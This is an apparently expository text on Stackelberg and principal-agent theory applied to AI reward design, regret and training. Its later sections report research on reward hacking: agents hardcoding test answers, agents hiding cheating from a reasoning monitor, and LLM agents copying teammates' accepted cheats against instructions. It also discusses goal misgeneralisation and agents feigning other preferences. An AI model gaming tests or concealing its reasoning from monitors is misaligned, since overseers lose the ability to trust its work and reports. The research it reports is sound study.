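Sometimes the leader can't make the response she wants strictly best for the follower. In the simplest case, she has one action and the follower has two responses, which give him the same payoff but give her 0 and 1. Her equilibrium payoff is 1, but if the follower might choose either response, she is guaranteed only 0, however small δ is.

Limits on what the leader can do may have the same effect. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and one guard, who must follow one of four schedules. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender uses three of the schedules equally often. This leaves the attacker indifferent between targets, and the equilibrium assumes he attacks target 2, which gives the defender −1/3. Without the schedules, she could break the tie by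 moving a little protection from target 2 to other targets. With them, any small change makes another target more attractive, and the best she can do near this commitment is almost −2/3. A quite different commitment, which uses the first and last schedules about half the time each, guarantees her almost −1/2.

Guo and colleagues point out that such constraints are common in practice, for example when air marshals have to follow flight schedules. An organisation that used the equilibrium payoff of −1/3 to decide how many guards to hire might hire too few.

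### Who has to leave the margin

The payoff-setter in the a/b/c game can't create a margin himself, because an incautious leader would shift towards a until the margin was gone. But if the leader knows that the agent makes errors of up to δ, she may want to leave a margin, and he can set the payoffs so that she benefits from doing so.

The payoffs that made the target unique gave her a bonus of 4ε for choosing it. To rule out response 2, she has to give up δ of this bonus, which is worthwhile only if 4ε is greater than δ. With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.03, the agent's payoffs in column 1 are −3.88 for a, 0.12 for b and −1.88 for c, and those in column 2 are still −2. Her best cautious commitment puts 0.505 on a and 0.495 on b. The agent then expects −1.9 from response 1 and −2 from response 2, so it plays response 1. She gets 2.02, and the payoff-setter's true value is 4.95, almost the full 5.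 With ε at 0.02, the same caution would leave her with 1.98, so she would do better to accept the certain 2 from response 2.

An agent's errors need not harm the leader, who sets the payoffs, very much if she knows about them and plans for them. If she assumes that the agent is perfect, she sets payoffs that make its options equally good, and a small error can then lead it to choose one she didn't want.

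### Making the rewards larger

Whoever sets the follower's payoffs can also change their scale. Multiplying them all by *c* > 1 leaves his exact best responses unchanged but makes every difference between his payoffs *c* times as large. The inducibility gap becomes *c*Δ, so if δ stays the same, the bound falls from δ/Δ to δ/(*c*Δ). With *c* = 10 in the U/D game, the leader needs to lower the probability of U only to 0.495, and she gets 3.495. Scaling can't remove an exact tie, because the difference between the tied payoffs stays zero.

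For a KL-regularised agent, the error doesn't grow with the scale of the rewards. The agent's average reward falls short of the best available by at most β ln(1/*b*), where *b* is the base policy's probability of the best outcome. With β at 1 and *b* at 10%, this limit is 2.3 whether the rewards differ by 3 or by 300. But larger rewards also move the agent further from its starting behaviour, which is why Wang and colleagues capped them.

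A cap on rewards limits how far they can be scaled up. If every reward must lie between 0 and *B*, no response can be better than another by more than *B*. The inducibility gap is then at most *B*, so the bound can't fall below δ/*B*.

Scaling also fails if the follower's errors grow with the rewards. A follower in the U/D game who overestimates the probability of U by 0.05 switches to L once the true probability passes 0.45, whether the payoffs are in ones or in thousands. Multiplying the payoffs by *c* also multiplies δ by *c*, so the bound doesn't change. Some training methods cancel the scale of the rewards. The usual form of GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by *c* leaves the advantages unchanged.

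In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study an overseer who sets rewards on a limited budget and faces no outside leader. In one example, an agent on a grid can walk to a goal worth 3 to it or to one worth 2. The overseer gets 1 if the agent crosses a certain square on the way to the lesser goal, and she can add reward to that square. With a budget of 1, she can only make the two routes equally good for the agent, so she gets 1 if it breaks the tie her way and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 1.5, she can make the route she prefers better for the agent by 0.5.

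Wu and colleagues proved that an overseer who is rewarded for visits to the squares where she can place rewards loses at most a share δ/*b* of her best payoff, where δ is the agent's average shortfall and *b* is the agent's loss from the best deterministic policy that isn't optimal for it. In the example with the larger budget, *b* is 0.5, so an agent with an average shortfall of 0.1 takes the wrong route at most 20% of the time, and the overseer gets at least 0.8. Wu and colleagues give a similar bound for an agent that also values randomness in its actions. Both bounds require a reward that stays optimal if the overseer changes it slightly. Such a reward exists exactly when she can reach her best result without using the whole budget.

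A tie between two routes is harmless if both cross the same rewarded squares and the overseer cares only about those squares. No reward on them can make the agent prefer one route to the other, but she doesn't mind which it takes. The tie matters if she cares about something she can't reward. In another of the paper's examples, she wants the agent to pass through one square but can place a reward only on a later square, which the agent can also reach by a different route. However large that reward is, it gives the agent no reason to choose the route she wants.

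### Finding the best cautious commitment

A commitment that mixes in a strategy making the wanted response strictly best is easy to compute, and it comes within δ/Δ of the best cautious commitment whenever Δ is greater than δ. When Δ is small, this may not be good enough, and improving on it is hard. Gan and colleagues proved that even finding a commitment within 1/(2*n*) of the best is NP-hard when the follower has *n* responses and payoffs are between 0 and 1.

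The proof encodes the known hard problem of choosing, from a collection of three-item sets, *k* sets that together contain each of 3*k* items exactly once. The leader has one action for each set. The follower has a safe response that always gives the leader a payoff of 1/*k*, a response for each item that gives her 0, and a response for each set that gives her the probability she put on that set. The response for an item is nearly best for the follower unless the sets containing that item have a total probability close to 1/*k*. The response for a set is nearly best once the set has more than a tiny probability. To guarantee herself 1/*k*, the leader must therefore give each set either almost no probability or at least 1/*k*, which means choosing *k* sets that cover every item. If no such choice exists, she can guarantee herself little more than 1/(2*k*).

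The problem is hard because there are many ways to divide the responses into those that are nearly best and those that aren't. Gan and colleagues' exact method checks them all, which is practical when the follower has only a few responses. For larger games, they give an approximate method that comes within ε of the best, with a running time that grows roughly as the number of leader actions raised to the power log(2*n*)/(2ε²).

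The problem is easier when the principal pays the agent. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best contract when the agent may choose any action within δ of his best. Suppose we guess the agent's best action and, among his nearly best actions, the one that is worst for the principal. Every other action must then either be worse for the agent than his best by at least δ or be at least as good for the principal as the guessed worst one. Each condition sets an upper limit on the average payment for that action. Since only one condition has to hold, the payment only has to stay within the higher limit.

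Which limit is higher depends on the action's average value minus its cost, since a payment only moves money from one party to the other. Once we list the actions in order of value minus cost, the agent's condition applies up to some point in the list and the principal's condition applies after it. With *n* actions, there are only *n* + 1 places for that point, and each gives a linear programme. Trying every guess brings the total to about *n*³ programmes. (The preprint attaches the two conditions to the wrong parts of the list, and swapping them corrects it.)

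The principal's loss from caution doesn't depend on the inducibility gap either. If values and costs lie between 0 and 1, it is at most 2√δ − δ. She starts with the ordinary optimal contract and gives the agent an extra share √δ of whatever she would have kept. An action that reduces that amount by √δ or more now reduces his bonus by at least √δ × √δ = δ, so he won't choose it. She therefore loses only the bonus and less than √δ from the amount she shares.

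In Dütting and colleagues' example, the agent is tied between the most demanding action and a less demanding one. The principal keeps 3.5 if he picks the demanding action and 2.5 if he picks the other. To make the demanding action worth 0.1 more to him than the other, she must raise the payment for the best result from 3 to 3.3, because the demanding action adds only 1/3 to that result's probability. The raise costs her 0.25 on average.

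To get anything, a principal must make working at least δ better for the agent than doing nothing, so she can keep at most the total surplus minus δ. Bacchiocchi and colleagues note that a leader in a Stackelberg game faces no such limit and may keep a large payoff even when δ is large.

*Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (2026) also has the principal pay for a margin, in a setting where the agent chooses a set of actions and receives a share of what they produce. If the agent's response is within τ of the best, the principal can compensate for the error by changing the share slightly, at a cost of order τ/ε, where ε is the approximation's accuracy parameter.

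## Whether trained agents respond as the theory assumes

The guarantees for approximate best responses assume that the follower's payoff is within δ of the best he could get. Learning theory gives one reason to expect a small δ from a trained agent. Some algorithms provably come close to a best response after enough rounds, provided the leader keeps the same strategy.

### Regret and swap regret

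An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned over a series of rounds by always taking the single action that turned out best. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it per round. If *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the payoff of action *a* in round *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the action the agent took, then after *n* rounds

regret = (1/*n*) × (max over *a* of Σ *u*ᵢ(*a*) − Σ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ)).

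A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret goes to zero as *n* grows, whatever the sequence of payoffs.

No deterministic algorithm has this property. An opponent who can predict the agent's next action can set that action's reward to 0 and every other action's reward to 1. The agent then gets no reward, while some fixed action would have given a reward of 1 in at least half the rounds. Randomising solves this problem. For example, the exponential weights algorithm gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the action's total reward so far. With *k* actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is at most 2√(ln *k*/*n*) after *n* rounds. For two actions, that is about 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000.

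Swap regret is a stricter measure. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned if, every time it took a given action, it had taken a particular other action instead. Each action can have a different replacement. An agent might have no ordinary regret and yet could have earned much more by playing M every time it played R. This can't happen with only two actions, because swap regret is then at most twice the ordinary regret.

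### What a fixed strategy earns

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, used these two measures to study how much a leader can earn when she cannot commit. In each round of their model, the agent chooses a strategy from past experience, and then the leader chooses hers. Let *U*\* be her payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which is what she could earn if she could commit and the agent responded perfectly.

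If the agent's regret is at most ρ, the leader can earn at least *U*\* minus a constant times √ρ by playing one suitably chosen strategy in every round. To choose it, she needs to know ρ but not which algorithm the agent uses. If the agent's swap regret is at most σ, she earns at most *U*\* plus a constant times σ, even if she knows the algorithm and changes her strategy every round. In a Stackelberg game with payoffs between −*B* and *B* and inducibility gap Δ, the first constant is 4*B*/√Δ and the second is 2*B*/Δ.

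The lower bound comes from averaging the agent's choices over all the rounds. When the leader's strategy never changes, this average is a randomised response whose expected payoff is within ρ of the best. The repeated game thus reduces to a one-shot game with an approximate best response.

The square root appears because regret limits only the agent's average shortfall. The agent can choose a response that is √ρ worse than its best one in a fraction √ρ of the rounds and still have a regret of ρ. The leader's loss can therefore be of order √ρ even with the best choice of margin, as it can against a follower who can randomise.

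In the U/D game, the leader's guarantee is 3.5 − 2√ρ, the same formula as before with ρ in place of δ. If the follower learns by exponential weights, she is guaranteed about 3.24 per round over 10,000 rounds and about 3.42 per round over a million. These figures are worst cases for any agent with that much regret.

Lin and Chen use a persuasion problem to show that no strategy can avoid the square-root loss. Suppose a firm wants investors to approve its projects, 30% of which are good. Investors gain 1 by approving a good project and lose 1 by approving a bad one. If investors are perfectly rational, the firm can recommend all the good projects and an equal number of bad ones, and investors will approve 60% of projects. If investors' decisions can be up to 0.01 worse than optimal on average, the firm can guarantee an approval rate of only about 45.5%. To do so, it must recommend fewer bad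 projects, so that investors lose more by ignoring a recommendation.

The upper bound has no square root because it concerns errors that help the leader. Suppose an agent's nearly best response gives the leader more than *U*\*. A small change to her strategy would make that response exactly best, and by definition she can't get more than *U*\* from an exact best response. Her original payoff can therefore exceed *U*\* only by about as much as the change lowers it. This argument fails if the agent has private information. In some auctions and Stackelberg games, leaders can then get much more than *U*\*, even if the agent has no swap regret.

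### What happens when the leader changes course

Some no-regret agents are open to exploitation by a leader who switches strategy. Lin and Chen demonstrate this with a persuasion problem, but similar payoffs also work in an ordinary Stackelberg game. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed strategy earns the leader more than 0 against a follower who responds optimally. She wants him to play R while she plays B, but R is a best response only if she plays A at least half the time, and she loses 2 whenever she plays A and he plays R.

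Now suppose the agent nearly always chooses the response with the highest total payoff so far, as exponential weights does. The leader plays A for 500 rounds and then B for 500. During the first half, the agent settles on L, and L's total reaches 50. After the switch, L loses 1 per round, so its total falls below zero after about 50 rounds. M now gains 1 per round, but it starts the second half at −500 and reaches zero only at the end. R has a total of zero throughout, so the agent plays R for about 450 rounds. The leader earns 2 in each of them, which averages about 0.9 per round over the whole game.

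The agent earns about 0 in total, and it would have earned about the same by always playing M or always playing R, so its regret is close to zero. But it would have earned 450 more by playing M in every round where it played R, so its swap regret is about 0.45 per round. An agent with no swap regret would have learned to play M after the switch, and the leader would have earned about 0.

A leader who never changes her strategy gets nearly the same payoff as one with a binding commitment, because the agent learns from experience what she does. A reward that an overseer holds fixed throughout training therefore works as a commitment, even if nobody promised to keep it. If the overseer changes the reward halfway through, the agent may keep responding to a blend of the old and new rewards. Low regret over the whole training run is then weak evidence that the agent responds well to the current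 reward.

An overseer can rely on these results for a trained neural network only if the reward stays fixed, the agent's regret is small when measured against everything it could have done (including behaviour it never tried), and the agent ends up pursuing the reward she meant.

### Rewards that change during training

A changing reward does no harm if the same behaviour stays best throughout. Suppose that under every version of the reward, the target behaviour earns at least *g* more than any alternative. Each departure from the target then adds at least *g* to the total regret, so an agent with average regret ρ per round departs from it in at most a fraction ρ/*g* of rounds.

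Some research on adaptive rewards aims to speed up learning without changing what the agent should learn. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a teacher who already knows the optimal policy designs rewards that help an agent find it faster. The teacher either designs the rewards once or keeps observing the agent's policy and chooses the rewards that would be most informative at that point. In a task where agents cross a grid of rooms, three agents with different starting policies received different rewards, which changed as they learned. Devidze lists invariance among the properties a designed reward should have, meaning that it should leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. An overseer who rewrites the reward because she dislikes the result is instead changing what the agent should learn.

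A leader may also need to vary her strategy at first because she doesn't know the agent's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that knowing only that the agent has low regret isn't enough to guarantee her Stackelberg value. They constructed two games in which the leader's payoffs are the same but the agent's differ. Whatever method she uses, some no-regret agent can keep her average payoff below her Stackelberg value by a constant amount in one of the two games, however long they play. She could get that value in both games if she knew which one she was playing, so the obstacle is learning the agent's payoffs.

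The leader can learn the agent's payoffs if she knows something about how the agent updates. Suppose the agent has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have given it a higher payoff in the last round. In the U/D game, the leader can play the midpoint of a range of candidate probabilities, see which way the agent moves, and discard half of the range. Ten steps locate the tipping point to within a thousandth. Zhang and colleagues give a second method for agents that use mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods, with a known step size. The leader plays one row at a time and infers the payoffs in that row from how the agent's probabilities change. She can't recover the scale of the payoffs or any constant added to a whole row, but neither affects the agent's best responses.

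In both cases, the leader explores for a small part of the game and then settles on one strategy, slightly inside the region where the response she wants is best. If the agent's total regret over *T* rounds grows like √*T*, the leader's average loss shrinks like *T* to the power −1/4, which is essentially the best possible rate. Ignoring constants, her average loss is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. The results are theoretical, but they suggest that an overseer who runs the training has an advantage over an outsider, because she knows the update rule.

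Withdrawing an incentive after the agent has learned is riskier. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who repeatedly decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. A mediator who knows the conditions wants both to invest, and can send them public signals and pay them. For some payoffs, signals aren't enough, even when combined with payments that shrink towards zero, so the mediator has to keep paying at least a fixed amount per round. For example, if investing were worth 0.2 less to a no-regret player than not investing, the player would eventually stop investing unless the payments kept making up the difference. Payments can shrink towards zero when the target is already a pure Nash equilibrium of a game without hidden information.

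The same applies to an agent that keeps learning after its original training. If it would prefer to do something else without the reward, the overseer must keep the reward in place for as long as the agent's policy can change.

### How small a trained network's regret is

The general regret bounds are of little use for a language model. They are much weaker when the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, as in most reinforcement learning. Lin and Chen point out that an agent can then run a separate learning algorithm for each situation. With *S* situations, *A* actions and *T* rounds, this gives an average regret of order √(*AS*/*T*). If we treat prompts as situations and answers as actions, even 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible answers each would take about 100 million attempts to bring the bound down to 0.1, and real language models have far more prompts and possible answers.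 Neural networks learn faster than this because they generalise from one prompt to another, but the bound then no longer applies, so we need experiments to find out whether their regret is small.

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with contracts. A principal and an agent move through a series of states. In each state, the principal offers payments that depend on the outcome, and the agent chooses an action that the principal can't see. As in the earlier contract example, the best payments can leave the agent indifferent between two actions, so a slightly lower offer would make it switch to the one that takes less effort. Ivanov and colleagues prevent this with small extra payments, which they call "nudging", and prove a bound on the principal's loss when she uses them.

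Their algorithm alternates between training the agent against the current contracts and improving the contracts against the current agent, using neural networks for both. In tests on randomly generated game trees, they froze the trained contracts and evaluated them against an agent that responded exactly. The principal came within 1–2% of her best possible payoff without nudging, although she recommended the right action in only about 90% of states. The mistakes were probably in states that play rarely reached or where little was at stake.

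This test mainly measures errors in the principal's contracts, since the final agent made no errors in its responses. Their second experiment is closer to an overseer's situation. In the Coin Game, two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. Each earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Their combined score is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, but agents trained separately don't do this. The principal learned payments that raised the combined score to the level of fully cooperative agents, and these payments totalled just over 30% of that score. An exact best response was too hard to compute in this game, so Ivanov and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the learned payments. The combined score stayed about the same, and the new agents followed the principal's recommendations in roughly 80–90% of states. Paying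 out a constant share of the score, with the same budget, worked much less well.

They also tested whether the new agents had found a better policy than the recommended one. With the other agent's policy held fixed, an agent's own policy earned about as much on average as the recommended one. This is evidence of low regret relative to the recommended policy, but an agent that had missed a far better strategy would also have passed the test. On a smaller grid, the method did need a form of nudging to work well.

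Later theory covers agents that are still learning their own payoffs. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) models an agent that estimates each option's value from experience and chooses the one with the highest estimate plus incentive. If the agent currently estimates two options at 0.6 and 0.4, an incentive slightly above 0.2 makes it choose the second. After some low payoffs from that option, the incentive needed might rise to 0.3. The principal knows the agent's rule but never sees its estimates, so she has to search for the right incentive and keep adjusting it.

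The agent also explores at random, with a probability that falls over time. The total loss of Liu and Ratliff's method over *T* rounds grows like *T* to the power 2/3, rather than *T* to the power 11/12 as in an earlier method designed for a simpler agent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss after a million rounds is 0.01 instead of 0.32. The theory thus fits an agent well if its errors come from exploration or imprecise estimates, because these errors shrink with time and the principal can plan for them.

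Researchers have done less to measure regret in systems built on large language models. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* describes a controller that sets a quality target and a cost subsidy, and an executor that responds by choosing how much context, prompting and tool use to spend on a task. Over 300 turns with a real model, the controller reduced the average token cost by 17.4% compared with a cautious baseline, with no statistically significant change in quality. The paper defines the executor's regret only relative to a restricted set of policies, and its experiments didn't estimate that regret. The saving therefore shows that the controller is useful, but not that the executor's choices are close to a best response.

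### A reward that differs from what the overseer meant

Even an agent with no regret may disappoint the overseer if the written reward isn't what she meant. Let *r* be the written reward and *v* the value she places on each behaviour, and suppose the two differ by at most η for every behaviour available to the agent. Then an agent whose behaviour is within δ of the best under *r* is within δ + 2η of the best under *v*. The 2η is added because *r* can be up to η too high for the agent's behaviour and up to η too low for the best behaviour under *v*.

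Small inaccuracies in the reward, like exploration and imprecise estimates, therefore have the same effect as a slightly larger δ, and a margin can allow for them. But the bound requires *r* and *v* to be close for every behaviour the agent could find, and an overseer can usually check only a few. One behaviour with a high reward and a low value is enough to make η large. A better-trained agent is more likely to find that behaviour, so reducing δ makes the result worse.

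In reward hacking, the agent exploits this kind of gap. It earns a high score through a flaw in the grading, for example by writing code that recognises a test and outputs the expected answer. Its regret under the written reward may be zero, so δ does not measure this failure.

Revising the reward to penalise hacking can open a different gap between the reward and what the designer wants. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) added a monitor to the training reward of coding agents to check their reasoning for signs of cheating. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. This was a good response to the revised reward, which penalised visible intent to cheat.

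Vaid's own study measures how much the same model's behaviour can vary when its training stays fixed. It consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that correct code always fails. Its instructions were not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. A program flagged possible cheating, and language models confirmed it without knowing which condition each agent was in.

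Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

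Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in view:

| Accepted cheats | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| **1** | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| **3** | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Part of this pattern fits the theory, in which a follower responds to what the leader actually does. Agents can see from the record that the system accepts anything that passes the visible tests, even if it breaks the written rule, so an agent that cares about acceptance should cheat. On this reading, the overseer's real commitment is her acceptance policy, and she can change the agents' behaviour by changing it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record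 had an added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

But 68% is still high, and an agent that wanted only acceptance would have little reason to copy code that the system had rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat, since every honest solution fails the faulty test and the teammate's code contains a way to pass it. Best-response theory doesn't account for this effect, because it assumes that the follower already knows all the available options.

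The models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 followed its instructions and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If acceptance were its payoff, it would have fallen short by the largest possible amount every time. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5.

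An overseer therefore can't assign a model one value of δ and expect it to hold in every setting. The rate of cheating in Vaid's main model rose from a few per cent to nearly 100% with no change to its weights or the rule against cheating. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this. The experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often such cascades start in ordinary use.

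### Goals that match the reward only in training

An accurate reward can also produce an agent that pursues something else. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that earns the same reward as the intended one in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the tutoring program is rewarded for giving hints, and every student in training is a beginner. It could learn to give hints or to give whatever helps beginners. Both policies have zero regret in training, but only the first still gives hints to an expert.

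The bound of δ + 2η also explains why this failure is hard to detect. If *r* is the goal the agent learned and *v* is the reward, η may be zero in every training situation and large in a new one, so regret measured during training does not limit η in new situations. To rule out the failure, the overseer would have to know that *r* and *v* agree in every situation the agent will meet after deployment.

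Vaid tested whether cheating carries over to new tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem then worked on a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit therefore depended mostly on the text of the conversation, as we would expect of models whose weights never changed. In the experiment on networks of 256 agents, up to 30% of agents cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 cheated on the second.

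Training can have more lasting effects. Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to hack rewards on some tasks also hacked them on unrelated tasks. In one of them, *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), hacking on harmless tasks led to other kinds of misaligned behaviour. These models had learned something broader than how to exploit a particular test, although both lessons would have earned the same reward in training. Nobody has yet shown whether an accepted cheat has the same effect if it enters the data used to train later agents.

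An agent that deliberately acts as if it had other preferences, like the follower in the theorem, would also have low regret in training. To tell it apart from an agent that had learned the intended goal, the overseer would need to observe a situation where the two behave differently.
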